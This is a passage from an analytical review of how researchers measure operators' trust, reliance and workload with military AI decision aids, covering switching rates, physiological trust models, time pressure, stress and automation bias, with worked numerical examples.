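The operator relied on the aid less than the 82 percent agreement rate suggests, because in 70 of the 82 agreements the operator had given the same answer before seeing any advice. When the advice conflicted with the operator's own answer, the operator usually ignored it, including in more than half of the cases where the advice was right. If an experiment shows the advice before the operator's first answer, researchers can measure only the 82 percent, because they don't know what the operator would have answered alone.

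The choice of denominator can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose the aid was right in 63 of the 70 trials where the operator and the aid agreed from the start, and wrong in the other 7. Overall, it was right in 83 trials and wrong in 17. The operator's final answer matched the aid's in 10 of those 17 trials, 7 where they agreed from the start and 3 where the operator switched to the aid's answer.

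| Measure | Share of disagreements | Share of all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches wrong advice | 3 / 10 = 30% | 10 / 17 = 59% |
| Final answer goes against right advice | 11 / 20 = 55% | 11 / 83 = 13% |

The operator seems too sceptical of the aid in the first column, but seems to go along with too many of its errors in the second. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The disagreements show how far the advice influenced the operator, because they exclude the 7 shared errors, which the operator made without any help from the aid. The column for all trials shows how many of the aid's errors would get past the operator in service, which a commander needs to know when deciding whether a human check makes the system safe. A report that the operator "followed wrong advice 30 percent of the time" is hard to interpret unless it gives the denominator.

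The same numbers also show whether the operator used the advice well. Alone, the operator would have been right in 73 trials (the 63 in which both were right and the 10 in which only the aid was wrong). With the advice, the operator was right in 79, so the advice helped. Always following it would have helped more, because the aid alone would have been right in 83.

A good operator switches more often when the advice is right than when it is wrong. This operator switched 45 percent of the time when the advice was right and 30 percent when it was wrong. However, the 15-point gap comes from only 30 trials and has a standard error of about 18 points, so it could easily be chance. Researchers can collect more disagreements by using harder pictures or a less accurate aid, but either change may affect trust.

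### Checking the machine and taking back control

Other behavioural measures record how closely operators supervise a machine. Researchers can count how many of its outputs an operator opens for inspection, or time each inspection. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, a paper on supervision in military aviation, gives the reasoning for such measures: operators with too little trust put extra effort into verifying the machine's output, while those with too much become less vigilant.

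But an operator may also check little because they have no time, like the air-defence operator with forty tracks. To tell the two cases apart, Richardson, Kintz and colleagues modelled trust and workload separately (*Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness*, 2025).

Taking back control seems a clearer sign of distrust. In driving simulators, researchers time how long people take to retake the wheel, and they could do the same with a pilot and an uncrewed wingman. But they can't tell whether the pilot was right to intervene without knowing what the wingman would have done next. A simulator can replay the scene from the same point without the intervention. In a real flight, nobody sees what would have happened, so a needless takeover and one that prevented a crash may look the same in the records.

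### Estimating trust from the body

Physiological measures could track trust continuously without asking operators questions. An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity. Electrodes on the fingers measure the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. Eye-tracking glasses record gaze, blinks and pupil size. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity at the scalp, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to estimate oxygen levels in the brain's outer layers.

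Because none of these sensors detects trust itself, researchers record the signals while people rate their trust, then fit a statistical model to predict the ratings from the signals. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, used all five kinds of sensor plus a chest band that records breathing. They combined the signals with "embedded measures", mostly records of what people clicked and how long they took.

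The 12 participants, seven men and five women with an average age of about 26, all held or were studying for a university degree. They supervised a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. Every 30 seconds it displayed two new classifications, each marked as troops or no troops. Participants could accept a classification without checking it, or open a review screen with a visual image, a thermal image and a third source of data, and then agree or disagree. As a second task, they chose places on a map for the satellites to photograph.

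Each participant used a different version of the system on each of four days. The system was right either 67 or 84 percent of the time, and it explained its confidence in either terse, robotic language or more natural language. Participants knew that the system changed from day to day, but not how. Each day had six trials of six minutes. The task paused every 45 seconds for participants to rate the statement "I trust this autonomous system" on a slider, which gave 2,304 ratings in all.

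Rindfuss and colleagues calculated 680 possible predictors from the sensors, clicks and background questionnaires. An automatic procedure discarded those that added little, and a linear regression combined the rest, about 320 on average, into a predicted rating. To test the model, they fitted it to five of the six trials each person completed each day and predicted the ratings in the remaining trials. They repeated this ten times, choosing at random which trials to leave out.

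They report the result as Q², which compares the model's errors on new data with those of a much simpler guess:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average rating)

On the Q² measure, a perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The model's average Q² was 0.64, so its squared errors were 36 percent as large as those from guessing the average. Its typical error was about 0.13 on a slider from 0 to 1. In one set of predictions, the error ranged from 0.07 for the most predictable participant to 0.21 for the least. The model did worse with people whose trust swung sharply, although a commander would especially want to detect a sudden loss of trust.

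The 0.64 applies only to new trials by people whose other trials were used to train the model. When Rindfuss and colleagues excluded all of a person's trials from training, the predictions became worse, but they do not report by how much. An air force therefore could not assume that the model would work on a newly arrived pilot.

The test was fairly easy, even as a test on people the model had already seen. For each trial it predicted, the model had trained on five others by the same person on the same day with the same version of the system. It could also use the participant's age and personality scores, which might almost identify an individual among only 12 people. Without a comparison against simply predicting the person's average rating from the other five trials that day, it is unclear how much the sensors added. One of the embedded measures available to the model was also a question,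 asked after the trial, about how much the participant had relied on the system's recommendation, although the sensors were meant to avoid such questions.

Richardson and colleagues used a model to predict trust in people whose data had been left out when fitting its weights. The model used heart, breathing, skin and eye signals from 10 participants, mostly students, who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. Its predictions of trust had a Q² of 0.58. This is probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the predictors using everyone's data and left each person out only when fitting the weights. *Generalizing Predictive Models of Situation Awareness to Unseen Participants* describes a similar difficulty with 31 participants in research on pilots' situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next.

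Another option is to fit a separate model to each operator. R&D World describes a Purdue University study in which 45 people wore EEG headsets and a skin sensor. A general model was about 71 percent accurate, and personal models did better but took longer to train. The extra training time might be worthwhile for a small group of pilots who fly the same aircraft for years, but it would be harder to justify for a headquarters whose staff change every few months.

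*An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues, 2026) used EEG alone with 10 people on the same satellite task. Its model treats trust as a hidden state that carries over from one moment to the next. The model's predictions for held-out trials had an average correlation of 0.60 with people's ratings, compared with 0.36 for a model that ignored the past. This supports the idea that trust builds on earlier experience, but a correlation of 0.60 leaves about 64 percent of the variation in ratings unexplained. Qin and colleagues also caution that slider ratings are not an objective record of trust. A sensor model that predicted the ratings perfectly would reproduce any errors in them.

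### Separating trust from workload and stress

The main problem with all these physiological models is that the same signals change with workload and stress. A faster heartbeat may mean that the operator doubts the machine, has too much to do, or is afraid. In their review *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, Canadian government researchers Sekkati, Lam and colleagues (2026) find that brain, eye, heart and skin signals also carry information about situation awareness. The embedded measures have the same problem. Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate trust from workload in their map measures, since people may turn to the map because they trust the system or neglect it because they are busy.

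Trust and workload often change together. In an experiment on routing a military convoy, for example, Pearson and colleagues (2016) found that trust in an automated tool fell as workload rose. A model trained on such data could predict trust quite well by detecting workload alone, but it would fail whenever the usual relationship did not hold, such as when an overloaded operator relies on a machine because they have come to trust it.

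Suppose a skin sensor gives these average readings under four conditions. The numbers are invented.

| | Reliable machine | Unreliable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Light workload | 10 | 12 |
| Heavy workload | 18 | 20 |

A researcher who compared only a reliable machine under light workload with an unreliable one under heavy workload would find a difference of 10, and might attribute all of it to trust. Testing both machines under both workloads would show that reliability accounts for 2 and workload for 8. The researcher should also ask participants to rate trust and workload separately in each condition, then check whether a model fitted under light workload still predicts trust under heavy workload.

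Even this design does not separate the two completely, because an unreliable machine creates work for its operator, who has more errors to find and correct. One remedy is to change people's trust without changing the machine. The researcher could give two groups different accounts of a classifier's testing, like those the West Point cadets read, then show both groups identical outputs and require the same number of checks. If the signals differed between the groups, the machine's errors could not be the reason. Adding an unpleasant noise to half the trials in each group would show how much the signals change with stress unrelated to the machine.

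Another useful test would be to have participants do the task without the machine, at several levels of difficulty, while wearing the same sensors. Since there would be no machine to trust, if the model's trust estimate still fell as the task became harder, the model would have to be detecting something else.

### Measuring workload

Workload is as hard to observe as trust. *Operator state monitoring for workload prediction and management*, a paper on aircraft crews, explains that researchers have to infer workload from people's ratings, task performance, and physiology.

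The best-known rating scale is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers often average the six ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 100. For instance, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) used it in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, in which people performed several simulated tasks at once at three levels of difficulty.

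The average can hide where the load comes from. Suppose two operators both score 50.

| | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Poor performance | Effort | Frustration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 80 | 10 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Operator B | 40 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 50 |

Operator A has too much to think about and too little time, while Operator B has an easier task but may be struggling to use the machine. Removing half the tracks from the screen would probably help A more than B. A researcher studying trust should therefore examine the six workload ratings separately, because frustration with an unreliable machine could raise the overall score even if the number of tasks hasn't increased.

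Richardson and colleagues measured workload on a ten-point scale. In three trials, participants gave the maximum score after the autonomous system had been unreliable. The researchers removed these trials because the scores reflected a task that the system had made impossible, rather than extremely high workload. Removing them was reasonable, but the trials show how easily a machine's failure can be recorded as workload.

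A secondary task measures workload through performance. The operator does the main job and, for example, also presses a button whenever a light comes on. As the main job takes up more of the operator's capacity, the button presses become slower or less frequent. The method needs no questionnaire, but the extra task adds to the workload, and some operators neglect it. Trust can also affect the results, because an operator who trusts the classifier watches it less and responds to the light faster. A quick response may therefore indicate either a low workload or too little supervision. Recording how often the operator checks the classifier would help distinguish the two.

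### Combining measures for a whole team

Organisations that test military equipment need to combine these measures. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, produced a framework for doing so. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) divides measures into capability, interaction and performance, and applies these divisions to the human, the machine and the team as a whole. Capability is what the team can do before the test begins, interaction is how its members work together during the mission, and performance is the result.

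| | Human | Machine | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Training, mission knowledge | Sensors, algorithms | Clear roles, flow of information |
| Interaction | Trust, workload, attention | Situation awareness, processing | Team trust, transfer of workload |
| Performance | Reliance, errors, speed | Reliance, errors, speed | Mission success, speed |

Trust and reliance are in separate rows, which fits the distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as an action. Workload is listed for both the individual and the team. For the team, a tester would record whether members can pass work to one another. Wojton and colleagues illustrate the need for team measures with a search-and-rescue mission in which a drone finds survivors, a robot brings them out of the rubble and a human medic treats them. Each could perform well alone, but the mission could fail if the robot brought survivors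 out faster than the medic could treat them.

Their central argument is that a mission's outcome is not enough to reveal a team's weaknesses. Suppose two air-defence crews each identify 95 of 100 aircraft correctly. One crew checks the classifier's labels and corrects some of them. The other accepts every label from a classifier that happens to be right 95 times. Both crews would get the same performance score, but if an enemy found a way to fool the classifier, the second crew would accept the wrong labels. Measuring how often each crew checked the labels would reveal the difference before that happened.

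The framework lists what to measure but not how to weight each measure. If a new display raises trust, lowers workload and slightly increases errors, the tester must decide whether it is an improvement. Wojton and colleagues also want measures to be quantitative and, where possible, objective, which is difficult for trust because even the sensor models depend on people's own ratings.

### Students and service members

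Most of the participants in these studies were not soldiers. *To Trust or Distrust AI* drew on an online sample. Qin and colleagues recruited from a university community, Richardson and colleagues mostly from students, and Rindfuss and colleagues' 12 participants came from fields such as aerospace engineering and geography. None of these last three studies, which used sensors, tested its model on serving personnel. The tasks were also limited. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* noted in 2022 that the few attempts to classify trust from brain signals in realistic settings had used very narrow tasks. The satellite task is richer, but it is still a simulation, and mistakes cost participants only part of a bonus.

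Switching after advice is more closely linked to military users because Kahn and colleagues used it with cadets. Their study shows that the measure is practical with people in military training. To validate it as a measure of trust, researchers would still need to show that switching tracks the cadets' attitudes and predicts how they use a real system.

Richardson and colleagues adapted a ten-point workload scale from Britain's Royal Aerospace Establishment, where researchers developed it for pilots in flight and later reported on a decade of practical use. That record may not carry over to Richardson and colleagues' model, because they modified the scale and their sample was mostly students.

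Service members may also answer differently from students. A junior operator may hesitate to report distrust of a system that the commander has chosen, especially if the commander can see the answers. Sensors might avoid this problem, but Richardson and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are less willing to accept technology that uses their personal data when their performance affects their careers. A pilot who fears that a stress reading could end a flying career has a reason to refuse the sensors, and if many pilots refuse, the rest may not be typical of the force. An armed force that wants reliable readings may therefore need to keep them out of personnel files.

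## Experiments on workload, time pressure and stress

An experimenter can give operators more work, less time or a reason to feel afraid without changing the machine. If their reliance on it then changes, the cause must lie in the operator or the task. Several such experiments have found that people relied on the machine more when they were busy or hurried. This does not mean that they trusted it more or were wrong to rely on it.

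### How load changes reliance

In the air-defence example, the operator has forty tracks on the screen and a classifier that labels each one. To check a label, the operator has to notice something odd about the track, look up its speed and altitude, and compare them with how a friendly or hostile aircraft would fly. These steps take attention, and with forty tracks the operator has less of it for each track and may never notice the odd altitude that would have prompted a check.

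Each check also carries more risk, because the operator leaves the other thirty-nine tracks unwatched while making it. *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002) cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people checked less and used the automation more as checking became more demanding.

Time pressure and stress can also narrow attention. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reviews research in which people under time pressure became less vigilant and used less of the available information. People also tend to start from the first information they see, called an anchor, and adjust away from it with effort. They stop adjusting sooner when hurried, so if an operator sees the classifier's label first, the final answer will probably stay close to it.

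Finally, load can reduce self-confidence. Under Lee and Moray's rule, an operator whose self-confidence falls below their trust in the classifier will start to use it, even if that trust has not changed.

These mechanisms need different remedies. A button that shows all the evidence for a label at once would make checking easier, but it would do little for an operator whose attention is so narrow that checking never comes to mind. Practice under heavy load might restore self-confidence. The mechanisms also apply only if taking advice requires no effort. If the operator has to open a menu or type a question to get it, load also makes the machine harder to use, and reliance may fall.

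### When more reliance is the better choice

Suppose a classifier labels aircraft as friendly or hostile and is right 90 percent of the time. An operator working alone is right 95 percent of the time with a minute to decide, but only 70 percent with seven seconds. The table shows the expected results for 100 aircraft if the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's.

| | One minute each | Seven seconds each |
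|---|---|---|
| Errors by the operator alone | 5 | 30 |
| Errors if the operator always follows the classifier | 10 | 10 |
| Disagreements in which the operator is right | 9.5 | 7 |
| Disagreements in which the classifier is right | 4.5 | 27 |

Following the classifier doubles the number of errors when the operator has a minute to decide, but cuts it by two-thirds when the operator has seven seconds. A sensible operator would therefore ignore the classifier in the first case and follow it in the second, while believing in both cases that it is right nine times in ten. Time pressure would then increase reliance without changing trust or introducing bias.

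The data could still make this operator look biased. The operator never switches to wrong advice when given a minute, but with seven seconds switches all seven times that wrong advice conflicts with a correct first answer. A researcher who reported only this change would miss the 27 errors that the classifier corrected.

In this example, the operator becomes as accurate as the classifier somewhere between seven seconds and a minute. An armed force could find that point by testing its operators without the aid under different time limits, to learn when a human check is likely to add errors.

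If the classifier were right only 60 percent of the time, relying on it would be a mistake at either speed, since even the hurried operator would do better alone. Greater reliance under pressure on a poor aid as well as a good one is therefore a sign of bias. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people search for targets in a simulated drone task and found that time pressure made them depend more on an automated aid. This improved performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not. Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could stop people from ignoring very reliable systems, but this would become harmful as soon as an enemy learned to fool the system.

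### Task load in a simulated air battle

Daly, a US Air Force captain, tested whether load changes the link between trust and use. He published an article on task load and trust with David Biros and Gregg Gunsch in 2004. His 40 participants were officers studying at the Air Force Institute of Technology and cadets from a nearby university. The simulator imitated the job of weapons directors, who guide fighters from a radar aircraft, but the participants had no experience of that job.

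In Daly's experiment, participants sent aircraft against an attacking force. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three clicks and some mouse positioning. Participants could instead accept the system's recommendations, either one at a time or all at once from a menu. Half of them read beforehand that an enemy attack had temporarily disabled the system and that its recommendations were now in question. Daly gave half of each group about 2.5 times the workload of the other half by adding friendly and enemy aircraft.

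| | Trust (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt raised, light load | 4.72 | 82% |
| No doubt raised, heavy load | 4.90 | 84% |
| Doubt raised, light load | 3.54 | 42% |
| Doubt raised, heavy load | 3.38 | 62% |

Among the participants who had reason to doubt the system, those with the heavy workload accepted 20 percentage points more of its recommendations than those with the light workload, although they trusted it no more. Across all 40 participants, trust correlated with use (r = 0.68), but workload also affected reliance independently of trust. In Pearson and colleagues' convoy experiment, trust fell as workload rose, which likewise gives no reason to think that busy people rely on machines because they trust them more.

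Daly concluded that load weakens the link between trust and use, so that busy people use a system even when they distrust it. His figures support this only moderately. Load increased acceptance by 20 percentage points in the groups where he had raised doubts and by 2 points in the groups where he had not. The 18-point difference has a standard error of about 9 points, so it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The groups without doubts also had little room to increase their use, since they already accepted more than 80 percent of the recommendations.

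Daly measured use by counting accepted recommendations, whether or not they were good, so the experiment does not show that the busy participants were wrong to accept more. Accepting them all from the menu also saved many clicks, and the saving grew with the number of aircraft. Repeating the experiment with equally quick manual controls would show how much of the 20 points came from the clicks.

### Time limits

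People can use a machine more often without handing over more of the thinking. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart (2009) gave people a strike-planning task and tightened its time requirements towards the end of the mission. They then used the automation more often, but the way they solved the problem did not change significantly, so they may have been doing the same work faster.

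*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece on military AI in Stanford's student newspaper, cites a more alarming result, that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. The figure comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a University of Pennsylvania preprint. Tripled odds are easy to misread as meaning that people followed the faulty AI three times as often.

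In one experiment by Shaw and Nave, 485 people answered reasoning questions for which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. They could consult an AI chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. About half the participants had 30 seconds per question, and the rest had no time limit.

The 30-second limit did not make people who consulted the chatbot follow its wrong answers more often. They followed wrong answers 72.3 percent of the time with the limit and 74.6 percent without it. They followed right answers less often with the limit (67.4 percent compared with 80.3 percent), possibly because asking the chatbot and reading its reply used up much of the time. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well people told right advice from wrong.

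The tripled odds come from a separate analysis that pools three experiments and covers the trials in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. The figures in the left column below are approximate and are derived from the changes Shaw and Nave report.

| Response to the chatbot's wrong answer | Without limit or rewards | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | 18% | 6% |
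| Rejected it and still answered wrongly | 6% | 14% |

The odds of following the wrong answer, rather than rejecting it and answering correctly, tripled from about 4 to 1 (76/18) to about 13 to 1 (80/6). But the share of people who followed the wrong answer rose by only about 4 points. The odds tripled mainly because those who rejected it were less able to find the right answer in time. The odds ratio is also very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88. The two analyses must have counted trials differently, because they give different rates of following the wrong answer under the time limit (80 and 72.3 percent).

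People who reject a wrong answer to a puzzle still fail if they cannot find the right one, but an analyst who rejects a building wrongly nominated as a target may prevent a wrongful strike without identifying it. If the same pattern held in a targeting cell, the time limit would mainly make it harder for the analyst to identify the building, and more time or better images would help more than a warning about overtrust.

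Time pressure was also not the main reason people followed the chatbot's mistakes, since they followed about three-quarters of them even without a time limit. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right, feedback that is rare in targeting. These participants rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 percent for the others.

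### When the advice appears

If people anchor on the first information they see, advice should influence them more when it comes before they form their own judgment, especially if they are in a hurry. Swaroop and colleagues tested this by asking people to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens based on symptoms and a set of rules. Some saw an AI recommendation with an explanation before they answered, some saw it only after giving a first answer, some had no AI, and some had a mixture of these.

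In an experiment with 316 people, some worked under time pressure, with a countdown for each puzzle and another for the whole session. Under pressure, people who saw the advice first were quicker and over-relied on the AI more than those with the other arrangements. The researchers did not find this pattern among people without time pressure.

In a smaller experiment with 159 people, the timer went on and off every five minutes. Adding time pressure changed people's behaviour, but removing it did not reverse the change. If this also happens over longer periods, operators who learn a system during a crisis could continue to check it too little when they have more time.

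The West Point cadets identified each aircraft before they saw the advice. These results suggest that a display that labels every track as it appears could produce more reliance under pressure than the cadets showed. However, showing advice after operators have made their own judgement also has limits. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which time pressure sometimes raised and sometimes lowered reliance on such advice, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. Swaroop's group also notes that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to correct advice.

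In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), a study funded by Britain's defence research laboratory, Baker, Hinton and colleagues studied much shorter delays. Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets and looked down from a simulated drone in poor light. A marker appeared over each object, and they had 2.5 seconds to say whether the object was a target. One AI aid coloured the marker red or blue at once and was right 78 percent of the time. The other waited roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90 percent of the time.

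| | Fast aid | Slow aid |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy when the aid was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Participants' accuracy when the aid was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that fast advice caused "blind compliance", while slow advice made people hesitate. "Blind compliance" is too strong, since people who always copied the aid would have scored zero when it was wrong. If people either copied the aid or ignored it on each answer, the share they copied equals their accuracy when the aid was right minus their accuracy when it was wrong. That share was 37 percent for the fast aid and 29 percent for the slow one, a fairly modest gap.

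Speed may not explain even that gap, because the fast aid was also less accurate. Some people may also have answered before the slow aid's advice appeared, so its mistakes could not have misled them. An experiment that compared fast and slow aids of equal accuracy, and recorded whether each answer came before or after the advice, would settle both questions.

The participants also wore EEG caps. A statistical model used their brain activity, recorded until 0.8 seconds after the marker appeared, to estimate whether each object was a target. When the fast aid was wrong, the model was right 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 50.2 percent for the participants' own answers. This suggests that people's brains sometimes registered the object correctly before they pressed the wrong button. However, the 70.1 percent figure may be too high, because the method selected the parts of the session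 and the response times at which the signals were easiest to tell apart.

With the slow aid, the model was right 75.8 percent of the time when the advice was wrong. But by the paper's own timings, the recordings ended before that advice appeared, so they cannot show a conflict between the advice and what the person saw. The team results also need caution. Baker and colleagues simulated teams of up to eight by combining answers from people who had worked alone. All 11.7 million simulated team decisions come from the same 17 people, and the slow aid was wrong on only about 15 of its 150 trials.

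### Stress without a deadline

A short deadline can cause stress, but it also leaves less time to think, so either could be the reason if hurried people rely more on a machine. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, separated the two by putting people under stress before the task instead of limiting their time during it.

Eighty people at the US Naval Postgraduate School took part, 75 of them on active duty. Half went through the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard laboratory procedure of giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic in front of judges. The other half did a harmless version. The stress test worked, since those who took it ended up with much higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva than the other group, and their scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose.

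Participants then predicted the next number in a repeating pattern, saw an AI partner's advice and gave a final answer. They alternated between two partners, one right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, but were told that both were right about 90 percent of the time. Everyone earned 40 cents per correct answer, but only half knew about the money. McGuire and Bernkopf measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which participants switched to the AI's answer.

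The researchers had predicted that stress would increase reliance, but it had no significant effect across the whole sample. Among the 63 men, stress reduced reliance on the better AI only in those who did not know about the money. This is weak evidence because it comes from one of several comparisons in a sample that the pandemic had kept smaller than planned.

Stress might nonetheless plausibly reduce reliance on a good machine. McGuire and Bernkopf review research in which stress impaired people's learning from feedback. A stressed operator might therefore fail to notice that one machine is usually right and treat it much like a worse one. In the men who showed the effect, the rate of reliance on the better AI was closer to the rate for the poorer one. Narrowed attention pushes operators towards accepting advice, while poor learning can make them reject good advice, so stress could raise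 or lower reliance overall.

### Laboratory deadlines and combat stress

Laboratory experiments with deadlines can show how accurate people are when they have little time to check. This is useful for planning because fear and tiredness are unlikely to make an operator more accurate than a rested volunteer with the same skill and the same seven seconds. If the volunteer is less accurate than the classifier, the operator in combat probably will be too, unless the enemy has found a way to fool the classifier.

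It is harder to predict whether a frightened operator will use the machine. Daly cites the organisational theorist Karl Weick's argument that people under strain abandon what they learned recently and fall back on older, simpler habits. A crew that has drilled for years with an automated system might therefore accept its labels without thinking, while one that learned to identify aircraft by hand and received the system last month might ignore it. Volunteers with half an hour of practice have neither habit, so they may not behave like either crew.

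Laboratory deadlines are also real, and participants can usually see the countdown. In combat, operators have to guess how long they have. An operator who believes a missile will arrive in ten seconds may accept the classifier's label, even if there are two minutes to check it. Accepting the label would be sensible if the ten-second deadline were real, but here it is a mistake, and an experiment with an accurate timer cannot reproduce it.

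None of these experiments kept people awake, exposed them to physical danger or lasted as long as a night watch. Daly's sessions took about two hours and Baker and colleagues' about two and a half. Researchers could come closer to combat conditions by testing soldiers before and after a field exercise that already deprives them of sleep. If only half the soldiers had a time limit at each test, the results would show whether exhaustion changes reliance even when there is plenty of time to check.

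## Experiments on machine behaviour: errors, confidence and explanations

Researchers can also hold the operator's workload constant and vary how often the machine makes mistakes, which kind it makes, and what information it gives about its advice. Participants usually lose trust after they notice a failure, but they find it much harder to tell which pieces of advice are wrong. Explanations and confidence scores can change how often people agree with the machine without helping them catch its errors.

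### Early and obvious errors

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report that a machine's failures, especially the first, can greatly reduce people's trust in it. An early failure does more damage partly because the operator has seen few successes to weigh against it, as in the Bayesian model. Romeo and Conti also describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2022) in which people who saw a system do well at first tended to tolerate its later errors, while a bad start could cause lasting distrust. Explanations of the system's output did not correct either first impression.

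Two operators might see a classifier make the same five mistakes in a hundred labels but trust it to different degrees, because one saw the mistakes in the first ten labels and the other in the last ten. An armed force could reduce this difference by training both operators on recorded cases in which errors occur at random points and as often as they do in service.

Obvious errors reduce trust more than subtle ones because operators notice them. An operator who sees a classifier label a large transport aircraft as a fighter in clear daylight may also assume, perhaps wrongly, that it does even worse with a small drone in haze. That would be a fair guess about a human trainee, but the cases that are difficult for machines are often different from those that are difficult for people. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) compared people's judgments of whether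 statements were true with those of an AI system. The correlation between the two was only 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones. How easy a person finds a case is therefore weak evidence of how well the machine will do on it.

### Why a reliable aid invites automation bias

If checking a label takes ten seconds and the classifier is right 80 percent of the time, an operator who checks every label finds an error about every 50 seconds. If the classifier is right 99 percent of the time, the operator finds one about every 17 minutes and has much less reason to keep looking. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) warn in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* that unreliable automation can lead people to reject good advice, while reliable automation can lead them to accept bad advice.

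A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows that people can perform badly when a system that began well makes mistakes. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

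| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These drops overstate the harm of wrong advice compared with no advice, because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column. The experiment also did not compare systems of different reliability, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the good start.

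Lyell and Coiera's *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017) reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias in single tasks, typically diagnoses that were hard to verify, as well as in multitasking. Researchers had long thought that the bias occurred only when people had several things to do at once. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), for example, found complacency where manual tasks competed with the automated one for the operator's attention. According to Romeo and Conti, Lyell and Coiera also argued that higher accuracy can increase the bias by strengthening users' trust.

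The evidence for this is only suggestive. Lyell and Coiera caution that few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, found that people missed errors the software did not flag and followed wrong alerts, but that neither task complexity nor interruptions made any difference. The experiment does not rule out an effect of verification difficulty, because a complex prescription may be no harder to verify than a simple one if the same reference book covers both.

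More automation bias does not necessarily mean more mistakes overall. Suppose an operator catches 60 percent of the errors made by a classifier that is 90 percent accurate, but only 20 percent of those made by one that is 99 percent accurate. The table shows how many wrong labels the operator misses in 1,000 cases, first in normal conditions and then when an enemy causes 100 more errors.

| | 90% classifier | 99% classifier |
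|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own errors | 100 | 10 |
| Errors that get past the operator | 40 | 8 |
| Errors that get past when an enemy causes 100 more | 80 | 88 |

The better classifier is much safer in normal conditions, even though its operator hardly checks it. But it becomes the more dangerous of the two once the enemy can cause more than 80 additional errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns of a similar problem in hospitals, where a usually reliable system may give a confident wrong answer in an unfamiliar kind of case, and a busy clinician may not question it. An armed force that buys a better classifier therefore still needs a way to notice changes in the classifier's error rate, such as regularly checking a random sample of labels.

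### False alarms and misses

Two systems that warn of hostile aircraft can have the same overall accuracy but cause different problems, depending on whether they more often raise false alarms or miss real threats. False alarms reduce compliance, because operators who have investigated many harmless tracks respond to the next alert more slowly or ignore it. Misses make operators less willing to leave the machine unwatched, so they go back to scanning the raw radar picture themselves, and the machine no longer saves them much work.

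False alarms can outnumber real ones when hostile aircraft are rare, as in the earlier example of a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, and that the aid catches 95 percent of the hostile tracks but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would then raise 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
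| Hostile | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Not hostile | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

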